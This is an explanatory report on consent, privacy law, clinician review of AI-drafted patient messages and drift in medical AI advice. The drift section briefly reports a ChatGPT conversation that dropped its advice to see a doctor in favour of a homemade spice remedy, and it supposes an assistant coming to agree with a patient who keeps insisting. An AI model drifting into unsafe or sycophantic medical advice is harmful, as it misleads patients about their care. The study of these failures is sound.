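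HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out how to write a scope. The scope for her prescriptions is `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, where "r" stands for read and "s" for search. An assistant that also adds or changes prescriptions needs further letters. A developer may instead ask for `patient/*.rs`, which covers every kind of data the server holds about her, including kinds the clinic adds later, such as genetic tests. HL7 advises developers to ask only for what their app needs.

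An access token's scope can be broader than what the patient agreed to in the consent record, so the server has to check both. If it checks only the token, the patient's exceptions have no effect.

The server should also keep a log of each request. In this invented extract, the assistant asks for more than she allowed, and she later withdraws her permission:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
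| 3 September, 21:14 | Assistant requests prescriptions | Sent |
| 3 September, 21:14 | Assistant requests psychiatric notes | Refused |
| 10 October, 08:30 | Patient withdraws consent | Status set to inactive |
| 10 October, 22:05 | Assistant requests prescriptions | Refused |

The last line is true only if the server checks the consent record each time the app uses the token, or cancels the token as soon as she withdraws consent. Otherwise a token issued at 08:00 might keep working until it expires. Many apps also hold a second token, which they use to get new ones while the patient is offline, and the server has to cancel that as well.

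With such a log, a patient can find out what data left the clinic, and a regulator can check whether the clinic respected her choices. The log can't show what the company did with the data afterwards.

### What remains after she withdraws

Withdrawing permission stops new retrievals. It does much less about copies and conclusions the assistant already has.

| Information | Before she withdraws | After she withdraws |
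|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions at the clinic | The assistant can fetch them | Refused |
| Psychiatric notes at the clinic | Refused | Refused |
| The company's copy of her prescriptions | Available for answers | Remains until the company deletes it |
| Old chats that mention lithium | In her history | Usually remain until she deletes them |
| Memories and summaries built from chats | May shape later answers | May remain and still shape answers |
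| A model trained on her chats | May have absorbed details | No reliable way to remove them |

When a patient disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but chats that already contain the information stay in the history. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records, although it can create them from conversations about those records. If a patient asked whether lithium was making her thirsty, ChatGPT might keep a memory of the lithium after she disconnects her clinic. She would have to delete the chat and the memory separately.

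Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that a deletion request should cover raw chats, stored profiles, summaries, and the indexes that software uses to search past text. They exclude the trained model because nobody has a dependable method for removing one person's data from a large model or proving that it is gone. They say companies should tell patients this before asking for permission to train on their data, and should leave sensitive chats out of training unless the patient explicitly agrees.

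### When a hidden note makes advice unsafe

Lisinopril and similar blood-pressure tablets can raise lithium in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level. Early signs of toxicity include trembling hands, nausea and diarrhoea. Suppose that a month after starting lisinopril, the patient tells the assistant about the cough and adds that her hands have been shaky.

The consent record above gives the assistant access to both medicines on her list. A good assistant would warn her about the combination and tell her to get an urgent blood test. But it still wouldn't have the psychiatrist's last note, which put her lithium level near the top of the safe range, so it might underestimate the danger.

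Suppose she had chosen the other design, and the clinic had put a psychiatric label on the lithium prescription too. The assistant would see only lisinopril. It would probably explain the cough correctly but attribute the shaking to poor sleep.

An AI health assistant might not be able to tell that part of a patient's record is missing. According to HL7's guide to scopes, a server can answer a search with the ordinary success code while leaving out items the app isn't allowed to see. If a patient's lithium is left out, the assistant receives the same medication list it would for someone who doesn't take lithium. Austria makes a related complaint that ChatGPT's unprompted health suggestions can sound complete even when the records behind them are not, and wants assistants to disclose what they base their answers on.

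An assistant could say, "I can see your prescriptions from one clinic. I can't see visit notes, and some medicines may be missing. Do you take anything else?" It should ask every patient this, because asking only when something is hidden would reveal that. A clinic could also check for interactions on its own server, where the whole record is available, and send the assistant only a warning that the patient should call a pharmacist. This protects the patient better but reveals a little about what she has hidden. Before she hides anything, the consent screen should explain that hiding a medicine can lead to bad advice.

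### OpenAI's change to its training terms

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations in the health area. When it opened the feature to US users on 23 July, it extended that promise to any chat that used connected records, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose".

The privacy notice that OpenAI updated on 19 November now excludes only the synced data itself from use in improving the company's models. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may use conversations that refer to connected records, and content derived from those records, which it says will make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The reported change is therefore real, and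 people on those plans have to opt out if they don't want this content used.

Synced data can end up in conversations. If she asks about her shaky hands and ChatGPT replies that she takes lithium and lisinopril, the chat now contains the relevant part of her record. OpenAI may train on that reply, even though it doesn't train on the synced prescriptions themselves.

Even after a patient opts out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if she rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. It doesn't train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. For hospitals that buy ChatGPT for Healthcare, the default is reversed, and OpenAI doesn't train on their content.

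The default for reading records seems to have loosened too. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected records unless the user had chosen to always allow it. By late November, the default was "Allow low-risk actions". This presumably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking each time, since the option comes after "Allow read actions" in a list that runs from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

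A company may have good reasons to learn from real health questions, and some patients would gladly help. But a patient who connected her records in July relied on a promise that no longer holds, and the November notice does not exempt her. A consent record with training set to "deny" would have made it harder to drop that promise quietly, because the company would have needed a new decision from her to change the setting.

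### Where the law protects the record

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects health information depending on who holds it. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle records on their behalf. A medication list in a clinic's computer is therefore covered, while the same list in a consumer app generally isn't. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* explains that another federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, gives patients the right to move their records into apps. Once they do, HIPAA usually doesn't cover the copy in the app.

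Among consumer assistants, Athni found that Amazon's One Medical assistant and Verily Me are marketed as HIPAA-compliant, while ChatGPT Health and Copilot Health are not, and the consumer version of Claude for Healthcare is not fully covered. OpenAI doesn't offer the contract that HIPAA requires between a clinic and a company handling its data, except in its separate products for hospitals and clinicians.

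Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, warned in January that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (quoted in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). The November change supports her second point, but her first is slightly overstated. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and OpenAI's notice acknowledges duties under health-data laws in Washington State and Nevada. Protection still varies by state and is generally weaker than a patient would expect after dealing with a hospital.

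HIPAA lets a clinic use a patient's record for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking for her consent. *The Consent Crisis*, an article in the newsletter AI Health Pulse, argues that many health systems have relied on this rule to justify training and using AI.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation applies to health data wherever the data goes, and it allows a company to process that data only on one of a short list of grounds. For a consumer app, the ground will usually be the person's explicit consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so the problem of old chats and trained models is only partly resolved.

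A newer regulation, the European Health Data Space, came into force in March 2025, and most of its main rules apply in stages from March 2029. Patients will be able to restrict which parts of their record health professionals see, and those professionals won't be told that a restriction exists. Lawmakers accepted the risk that clinicians will miss hidden information in order to protect privacy, but the regulation requires that patients be told their care may suffer. It also lets approved users train algorithms on patients' health data in secure environments unless the patient opts out, so the default for that kind of training is closer to OpenAI's than one might expect.

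### Telling patients that AI wrote the message

Patients can't agree to advice from an AI system if they think a person wrote it. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

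AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed human provider has read and reviewed from its notice requirement. If the woman's clinic uses prior review, it can send her an AI-written answer about her cough without telling her that AI wrote it. If the clinic's software answers her directly under a standing plan, the answer must include the notice. AB 3030 doesn't cover consumer chatbots that aren't part of a clinic, although their users generally know they are talking to a machine. Since January 2026, a second California law, AB 489, has barred AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

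The exemption makes sense if the doctor reviews the message closely enough to make it their own, but less so if they skim the draft and press send. It also gives busy clinics a reason to have someone glance over messages instead of labeling them as AI-generated.

Most people want to be told when AI is used in their health care. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed about 2,000 US adults. Roughly 63% said it was "very true" that being notified mattered to them, and about 5% said it was not true at all. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, cites a University of Michigan study in which most patients welcomed AI in medicine as long as their clinician still reviewed the information.

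Telling patients that AI wrote a reply seems to lower their satisfaction slightly. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, showed 1,455 people from a Duke University Health System patient panel replies to invented patient questions, including one about a medicine's side effects. Respondents liked the AI drafts slightly better than the human ones, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points, and more than three-quarters were satisfied whichever author they were told about.

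A difference of a tenth of a point is a poor reason not to tell patients that software answered their questions. The survey respondents were on a panel that had volunteered to advise the hospital, and they were judging replies to someone else's question. A frightened patient who learns afterwards that software answered her question about a possible cancer may lose far more trust than this kind of survey can measure.

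### Whether a click is enough

One argument against click-through consent is that patients know little about what they are agreeing to. Jordan Dale, a hospital doctor who also heads AI at Houston Methodist, tells Benton that very few consumers read the policies explaining whether a company stores their data or trains on it. Even careful readers may be confused, because OpenAI invites people to connect their whole medical history to ChatGPT but asks users on a general help page not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

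Companies may still treat the click as broad agreement. In a privacy lawsuit over the disclosure of users' prompts, OpenAI argued that all of the plaintiff's claims are barred because she had accepted its terms and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Whether a click could also shift the legal risk of medical harm is a separate question.

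Defenders reply that clinics don't set a high standard either. At a first visit, a patient typically signs a form confirming that she has received the privacy notice, often without reading it. She usually can't tell her clinic to share her medicines but not her notes, set an end date for sharing, or see who has looked at her records. An app that let her do all three would give her more control over her data than she has now.

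Liu and Liu have worked out what a layered system might look like. They sort what a user types into four tiers, with stricter rules as sensitivity rises:

- General health questions need only the consent given at sign-up.
- To keep what a user writes about her mental health, the company must ask at that moment. If she refuses, the conversation continues and the company doesn't routinely keep it.
- In a crisis, the software offers help immediately and doesn't stop to ask about data.
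- A long-term health history needs explicit permission, which lapses unless the user renews it.

The system has to read a message before it knows which tier applies, so some processing always happens before the patient gives consent for that tier. Liu and Liu would limit this first step to sorting. They also want companies to test whether people understand the choices, rather than count how many complete the form. Nobody has yet shown that patients would understand the proposed scheme better than a single consent button. People who face too many questions may accept everything, in which case the defaults matter more than the number of options.

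The defenders are more convincing about data, provided that the default settings protect patients and withdrawing consent also covers copies of their data, but the critics are more convincing about medical risk. Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the alternatives are. An equivalent consent screen for the woman with the cough would have to tell her how often the assistant misses an emergency, which medicines it may have no record of, and that she could call a pharmacist instead. A company can't honestly tell her how often the assistant misses an emergency until somebody has measured the error rate of the version she is about to use.

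## Whether reviewing clinicians catch errors

A clinic can tell the woman with the cough that a doctor reads every AI-written answer before she gets it, but that review protects her only if the doctor notices the errors. The largest body of evidence comes from patient portals, where clinicians at some US health systems have been editing AI-drafted replies since 2023. In experiments with planted errors, physicians missed many of them. Better drafts could also make reviewers less watchful.

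### How a drafted reply reaches the patient

When a patient sends a question through the portal, the clinic's record software passes it to a language model with instructions and some details from her file. In Stanford's system, the details available at that point include her name, the department, the last visit note and the earlier messages (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*). The model drafts a reply, which a doctor or nurse sees on opening her message. The clinician can edit the draft or ignore it and write a reply from scratch (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). The patient receives a reply only after the clinician sends it.

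Omissions are harder to see than mistakes such as the wrong name in the greeting. Suppose a draft reply tells a patient that a dry cough is a known side effect of lisinopril, that she should keep taking the drug and that the clinic will call this week. Every sentence is correct, but the draft doesn't tell her to get emergency help if her lips or tongue swell. To notice this, the doctor has to check what the reply says and also think about what it should include.

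A missed mistake can seriously harm a patient. For *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, Shan Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to Hu and colleagues. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that figure is a poor guide to today's drafts, but the study showed early on that fluent replies could be dangerous if nobody corrected them.

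### Experiments with planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies and asked them to answer the patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Roughly two-thirds of the physicians missed each error, and seven to nine of the 20 (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited. Some physicians therefore edited a faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that the physician checked the draft carefully.

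The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer, but experiments on diagnosis have had similar results. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse through the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The planted suggestion was that she had ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited a test result the physicians had never received.

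In an older experiment that Bihorac also describes, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with systematically biased AI predictions. Dratsch and colleagues similarly showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down their results by the radiologists' level of experience.

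| Experiment | Measure | Sound advice or no advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi, 44 physicians | Reasoning score over six cases | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Jabbour, 457 clinicians | Diagnostic accuracy | Unaided baseline | 11.3 points lower |
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch, very experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% | 45.5% |

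The drop in the first row probably understates the effect of wrong suggestions, because only three of the six suggestions were wrong. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians given the wrong suggestions scored about 23 points lower on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the bad advice.

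Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These numbers don't apply directly to a clinic, because the AI product in the mammogram study was fictitious and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, an error rate that hospitals would not accept for long.

### What happens in working clinics

In practice, clinicians do not use most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 staff at a large New York health system led by Soumik Mandal, reports that 19.4% were used. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, overall rates were mostly between 12% and 20%, though one pilot reached 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. In that pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

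Low use is somewhat reassuring, since a doctor who discards a draft can't pass on its mistakes, but it doesn't show that the doctor read the draft closely. Many clinicians disliked the tone or found the drafts too long. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, as Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports.

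The effect on time is small and inconsistent. Replies in New York went out 6.76% faster, saving about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But reading a draft as well as the patient's message took an estimated 135% longer than reading the message alone, and the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. In another pilot in the review by Hu and colleagues, reading times and replies were longer, and the time spent replying did not change. Staff often felt less burdened even when they saved no time.

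Chen and colleagues at Stanford ran an AI error checker over 1,570 drafts from late 2024 and early 2025 to compare the ones clinicians used with the ones they discarded. The 132 used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, and the 1,438 discarded drafts averaged 0.69. Clinicians were therefore filtering out worse drafts, and they were good at rejecting those that left the question unanswered or contained another patient's data. A few subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failure to send the patient for urgent care and missing advice on when to seek help. That fits the idea that clinicians miss omissions, but the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or at most one or two of the 132 drafts. The team also checked the drafts, not the replies clinicians sent, so some clinicians may have added the missing advice.

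Portal studies have mostly measured edits, time spent and opinions, and provide little evidence on harm. The best evidence on harm comes from a different kind of tool, used at 16 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health. Clinicians there could request advice from GPT-4o after writing up a visit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these visits. The advice was potentially harmful in 115. Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of those cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

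These clinicians adopted at least part of the bad advice 58% of the time, about as often as physicians missed the planted errors in the simulated inbox. They also often did not act on good advice. The tool helped remove a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 visits, but a risk remained in 548.

Two other findings are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation may be easier to check than an AI-drafted reply, because a reviewer who knows what the speaker said can compare the text with it, while a drafted reply has no such original. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits, researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors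 who had its help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy its output wholesale, but the trial didn't use planted errors to test whether they would catch mistakes.

### Why better drafts may get less careful review

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aviation, where crews accepted a system's recommendation and disregarded instruments that contradicted it. Relying on a system can be reasonable, since it saves effort and the system is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made a correct decision much more likely, but incorrect support made them less accurate than people working alone. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check.

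As the assistant improves, the reviewer gets less practice at finding errors and less reward for looking. A doctor who handles 40 drafts a day would see four serious errors daily if one draft in ten had one, but only one about every 25 working days if the rate were one in a thousand. Checking each draft against the record would then turn up nothing for weeks while new messages kept arriving, and most people would start to skim. They would have to skim if the clinic had cut its staffing because the drafts were so good.

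A more accurate model can leave patients barely safer if doctors review its drafts less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 drafts in 100 contain a serious error and the doctor catches four out of five, so 1 bad reply in 100 reaches a patient. A new model cuts the errors to 1 in 100, but the doctor has relaxed and catches only one in five. Now 0.8 bad replies in 100 reach patients, a drop of only 20%, even though 80% fewer drafts contain a serious error.

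People who want less prior review can use the same arithmetic. In the second case, the doctor stops one bad reply in every 500, and an hour spent reading drafts might do more good if spent seeing patients. That depends on how much harm the one bad reply would have done.

AI-drafted replies to patients are improving. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a widely used record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two newer systems run by the hospital, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to spend much less effort editing them. The study did not measure safety. If clinicians start using most drafts instead of a fifth of them, catching the remaining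 errors will depend far more on how carefully they read.

The claim that review will get worse as drafts get better is still a prediction, because none of these experiments compared reviewers who encountered errors often with reviewers who encountered them rarely. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes the idea that fluent, confident text worsens automation bias as plausible but untested. Clinicians who rely on drafts may also gradually lose the skill to judge them.

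### When the doctor and the chatbot make the same mistake

Review works best when the reviewer and the software make mistakes on different cases. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. That figure rises to 10% if they are always wrong about the same patients, and the reviewer then catches none of the software's errors.

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a recent paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. An experiment published in *NEJM AI* gives some support to part of this argument. Language models in the study showed the same kinds of bias as doctors, often more strongly, according to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025). The models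 dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Grounding an assistant in the clinician's notes makes it more likely to repeat the clinician's mistake. Suppose the doctor saw the woman last week, thought she had a cold and wrote "viral cough" in the note. The woman now asks through the portal whether her tablet could be to blame. The software gives the model last week's note, and the model drafts a reply about viruses. The draft reassures the doctor because it looks like a second opinion, but the model based it on the doctor's own note.

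Two checks aren't automatically twice as safe as one, but the combination isn't always worse than either check alone. A model that reads the whole medication list may still flag the lisinopril.

### Ways to improve review

Defenders of prior review have proposed several changes to the task so that bored doctors don't just skim a queue, but there is little evidence that these changes work.

Doctors should be harder to mislead if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's draft. Writing a full answer first would defeat the purpose of a draft, but doctors could make a single choice on screen, such as keep taking the tablet, stop it or come in today, before the AI's reply appears. If the reply didn't match their choice, they would know to slow down. Deciding first may reduce the problem, but it doesn't remove it. The Kenyan clinicians in effect worked in this order, because they wrote their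 notes before asking for advice, and they still adopted at least part of 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a page that puts the patient's charts beside the sentences they support. Three physicians used it to review 24 reports and changed about 8.3% of the content. They found the layout helpful for checking, but rated the time it took at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no different from writing by hand. They checked everything because they felt responsible for the result. This suggests good review, but the study didn't plant errors to test whether the physicians would catch them. In Jabbour's experiment, highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to restore accuracy. A link to the patient's last kidney test is probably more useful than a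 highlighted image, because the doctor can use the test result to show that the draft is wrong.

**Planting test errors.** Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into real luggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A clinic could do the same with drafts, provided that the software blocks a planted error if the doctor presses send. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the clinic could measure how many they catch. A precise measurement needs a fair number of tests. If a doctor catches 45 out of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The published experiments used planted errors to show that reviewers miss them, and didn't test whether planting errors regularly helps reviewers catch more.

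**Smaller queues.** The New York team suggested drafting replies only to the kinds of messages where clinicians are likely to use the drafts. Four-fifths of the messages there got no reply, so this could save clinicians a lot of pointless reading. None of these studies tested whether doctors with fewer drafts to review catch more errors. It seems very likely that they would, but giving each draft more attention would also use up some of the time that drafting was supposed to save.

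**Reviewing only uncertain cases.** If software could pick out the risky drafts, doctors could read those carefully and skip the rest. The Stanford error checker suggests this is hard. In a sample of 100 drafts, half of them chosen because an automated check had flagged an error, a physician found errors in 57. The better version of the checker flagged 36, so it must have missed at least 21. It did particularly badly on violations of the clinic's own working rules, many of them unwritten. A checker like this would help as an extra warning, but if it were used to decide which drafts doctors never see, a large share of the faulty ones would go unreviewed.

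The way a doctor corrects a draft can also affect whether it contains errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced new errors. A product that offers this option should show the doctor the revised text before sending it.

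The most promising results come from having the AI check the clinician instead. Penda Health later tested this across 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits that triggered a red warning also fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians seem to have learned from the tool. Patients' recovery didn't differ significantly, with 3.8% saying they felt no better when their clinician had the tool, compared with 4.3% when their clinician didn't. Software is better suited to checking than a person is because it doesn't get bored after many cases. But a clinician has to do the work first, so this arrangement can't provide answers to patients who have no clinician.

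### How to read an agreement rate

Companies often cite the agreement rate as proof that their software is safe. But a reviewer can reject a bad recommendation or a sound one, so if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound ones the reviewer rejects, then

agreement rate = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Very different clinics can end up with the same number. Both of these invented ones have an agreement rate of 97%:

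| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Good software, careful reviewer | Worse software, hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer rejects | 18 | 25 |
| Sound ones the reviewer rejects | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong ones that get approved | 2 | 75 |

The 91% agreement in Utah's renewal pilot is ambiguous in the same way. A high rate does show that reviewers seldom saw something they objected to, which helps rule out frequent, obvious mistakes, since software that made them would probably score badly. But it doesn't show how many mistakes went unnoticed, and it gives a missed emergency the same weight as a clumsy sentence. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the New York staff left four out of five drafts unused, often for reasons unrelated to safety.

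Planted errors would make the number much more informative. If tests in the second clinic had shown that the reviewer catches a quarter of planted errors, the 25 genuine errors the reviewer rejected would imply about 100 in total, of which the reviewer had approved 75. This estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and errors invented for a test are probably easier to spot.

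Another option is to have a second clinician decide some cases without seeing the software's recommendation. If the two agree, it isn't because the clinician deferred to the software. Both may still make the same mistake, such as blaming a virus for a cough that lisinopril caused, and the clinic would discover it only by following up with the patient.

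## Whether clinician input prevents drift in advice

Supporters of clinician control expect doctors' instructions and corrections to keep an assistant's advice from drifting. This works fairly well when the assistant uses fixed rules to apply numbers set by a doctor, but less reliably when a doctor reviews text written by a language model.

### Where drift comes from

Advice can drift because of something the company, the patient or the clinic does, or fails to do.

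| Source of drift | What might happen to the advice about the cough |
|---|---|
| New model version | The new model recommends stopping the tablet slightly more often |
| Changed prompt or company policy | The company asks for shorter answers, and the model leaves out the warning about swollen lips |
| Long conversation | The patient insists that the tablet is harming her, and by the tenth message the assistant agrees |
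| Out-of-date plan | The assistant keeps following "keep taking it" after a kidney test that should have changed the plan |
| Shift among clinicians | Reviewers get used to drafts without the warning and stop adding it |

In the first two cases, somebody decided to release the model or shorten the answers, but probably without thinking about lisinopril, so the change in advice is a side effect.

A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that "GPT-4" covered a series of versions that behaved differently, although reviews of medical research often treat them as one model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller case from programming, in which a database function from one of Anthropic's models passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, under the same model name. The paper suggests that the company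 may have changed its systems without announcing it, but a single repeat can't rule out chance.

Advice can also change within one conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected real chats from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* In one, ChatGPT first advised seeing a doctor, but later dropped that advice and endorsed an 8-to-12-week trial of a homemade spice mix for chronic rheumatism.

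### Why a small shift in one assistant matters

A doctor who became slightly too ready to stop lisinopril might wrongly tell 2 more in every 100 patients with a cough to stop taking it. If 50 of the doctor's patients developed the cough in a year, that would be one extra mistake. An assistant that shifted by the same amount while answering a million such patients would make 20,000 extra mistakes.

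Changes in individual doctors' advice also partly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 doctors each change how often they stop the tablet, typically by 5 percentage points, some upwards and some downwards. If they change independently, their average typically moves by only 5/√1000, or about 0.16 points. If one assistant changes by 5 points, the whole change affects all its users.

A shift in a widely used assistant's advice is also harder for a patient to avoid. She can get a second opinion from another doctor, but another product built on the same model may well repeat the mistake. However, one good update can also correct an error for everybody at once.

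### What happened when researchers repeated the questions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step and labelled almost every number composite.

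Its score on US medical licensing questions fell much less, but more of its answers changed than the score suggests. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, found the same when they put 12 cases of thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer to three chatbots in April 2024 and again 11 months later.

| Test | First score | Second score | Answers that changed |
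|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing questions, GPT-4 | 86.6% | 82.4% | 12.2% |
| Thyroid cases, ChatGPT | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Thyroid cases, Gemini | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Thyroid cases, Copilot | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

GPT-4's score dropped by 4.2 percentage points, but between 4.2% and 8.2% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong, with corrections to other answers offsetting part of the loss. The thyroid scores count answers that matched professional guidelines. All three chatbots improved overall, even though some of their new answers moved away from the guidelines. Twelve cases are very few, and a chatbot can change its answer between two runs on the same day, so updates may not have caused all of these changes.

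Drift can be an improvement. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, tested ChatGPT on 191 UK licensing questions in June 2023 and December 2024, choosing "GPT-4" from the menu both times. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. They couldn't tell how the model under that name had changed, and the questions were publicly available, so a later version might have been trained on them.

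Exam scores don't measure how cautious an answer is. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers with a disclaimer, meaning an explicit statement that the model isn't a medical professional. The share fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

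That large drop matters less for questions like the one from the woman with the cough, because even the 2022 model put disclaimers in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health. The study also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a model that replaced boilerplate disclaimers with good referrals would have scored worse.

The trend may not have continued. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, searched answers to 50 patient questions for phrases such as "I can't", in which the model limits its own role. These phrases appeared in 6.0% of ChatGPT's answers with GPT-5.3 and 24.7% with GPT-5.4. This is a different measure from the disclaimer count, but it suggests that an assistant's caution can change a good deal from one version to the next.

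An AI judge rated the safety of 14,420 real health conversations collected by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, each with a single ChatGPT model. Depending on the country, it rated 4.6% to 22.2% of conversations with GPT-3.5 as high-risk, and 28.9% to 37.1% of those with GPT-5.1. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

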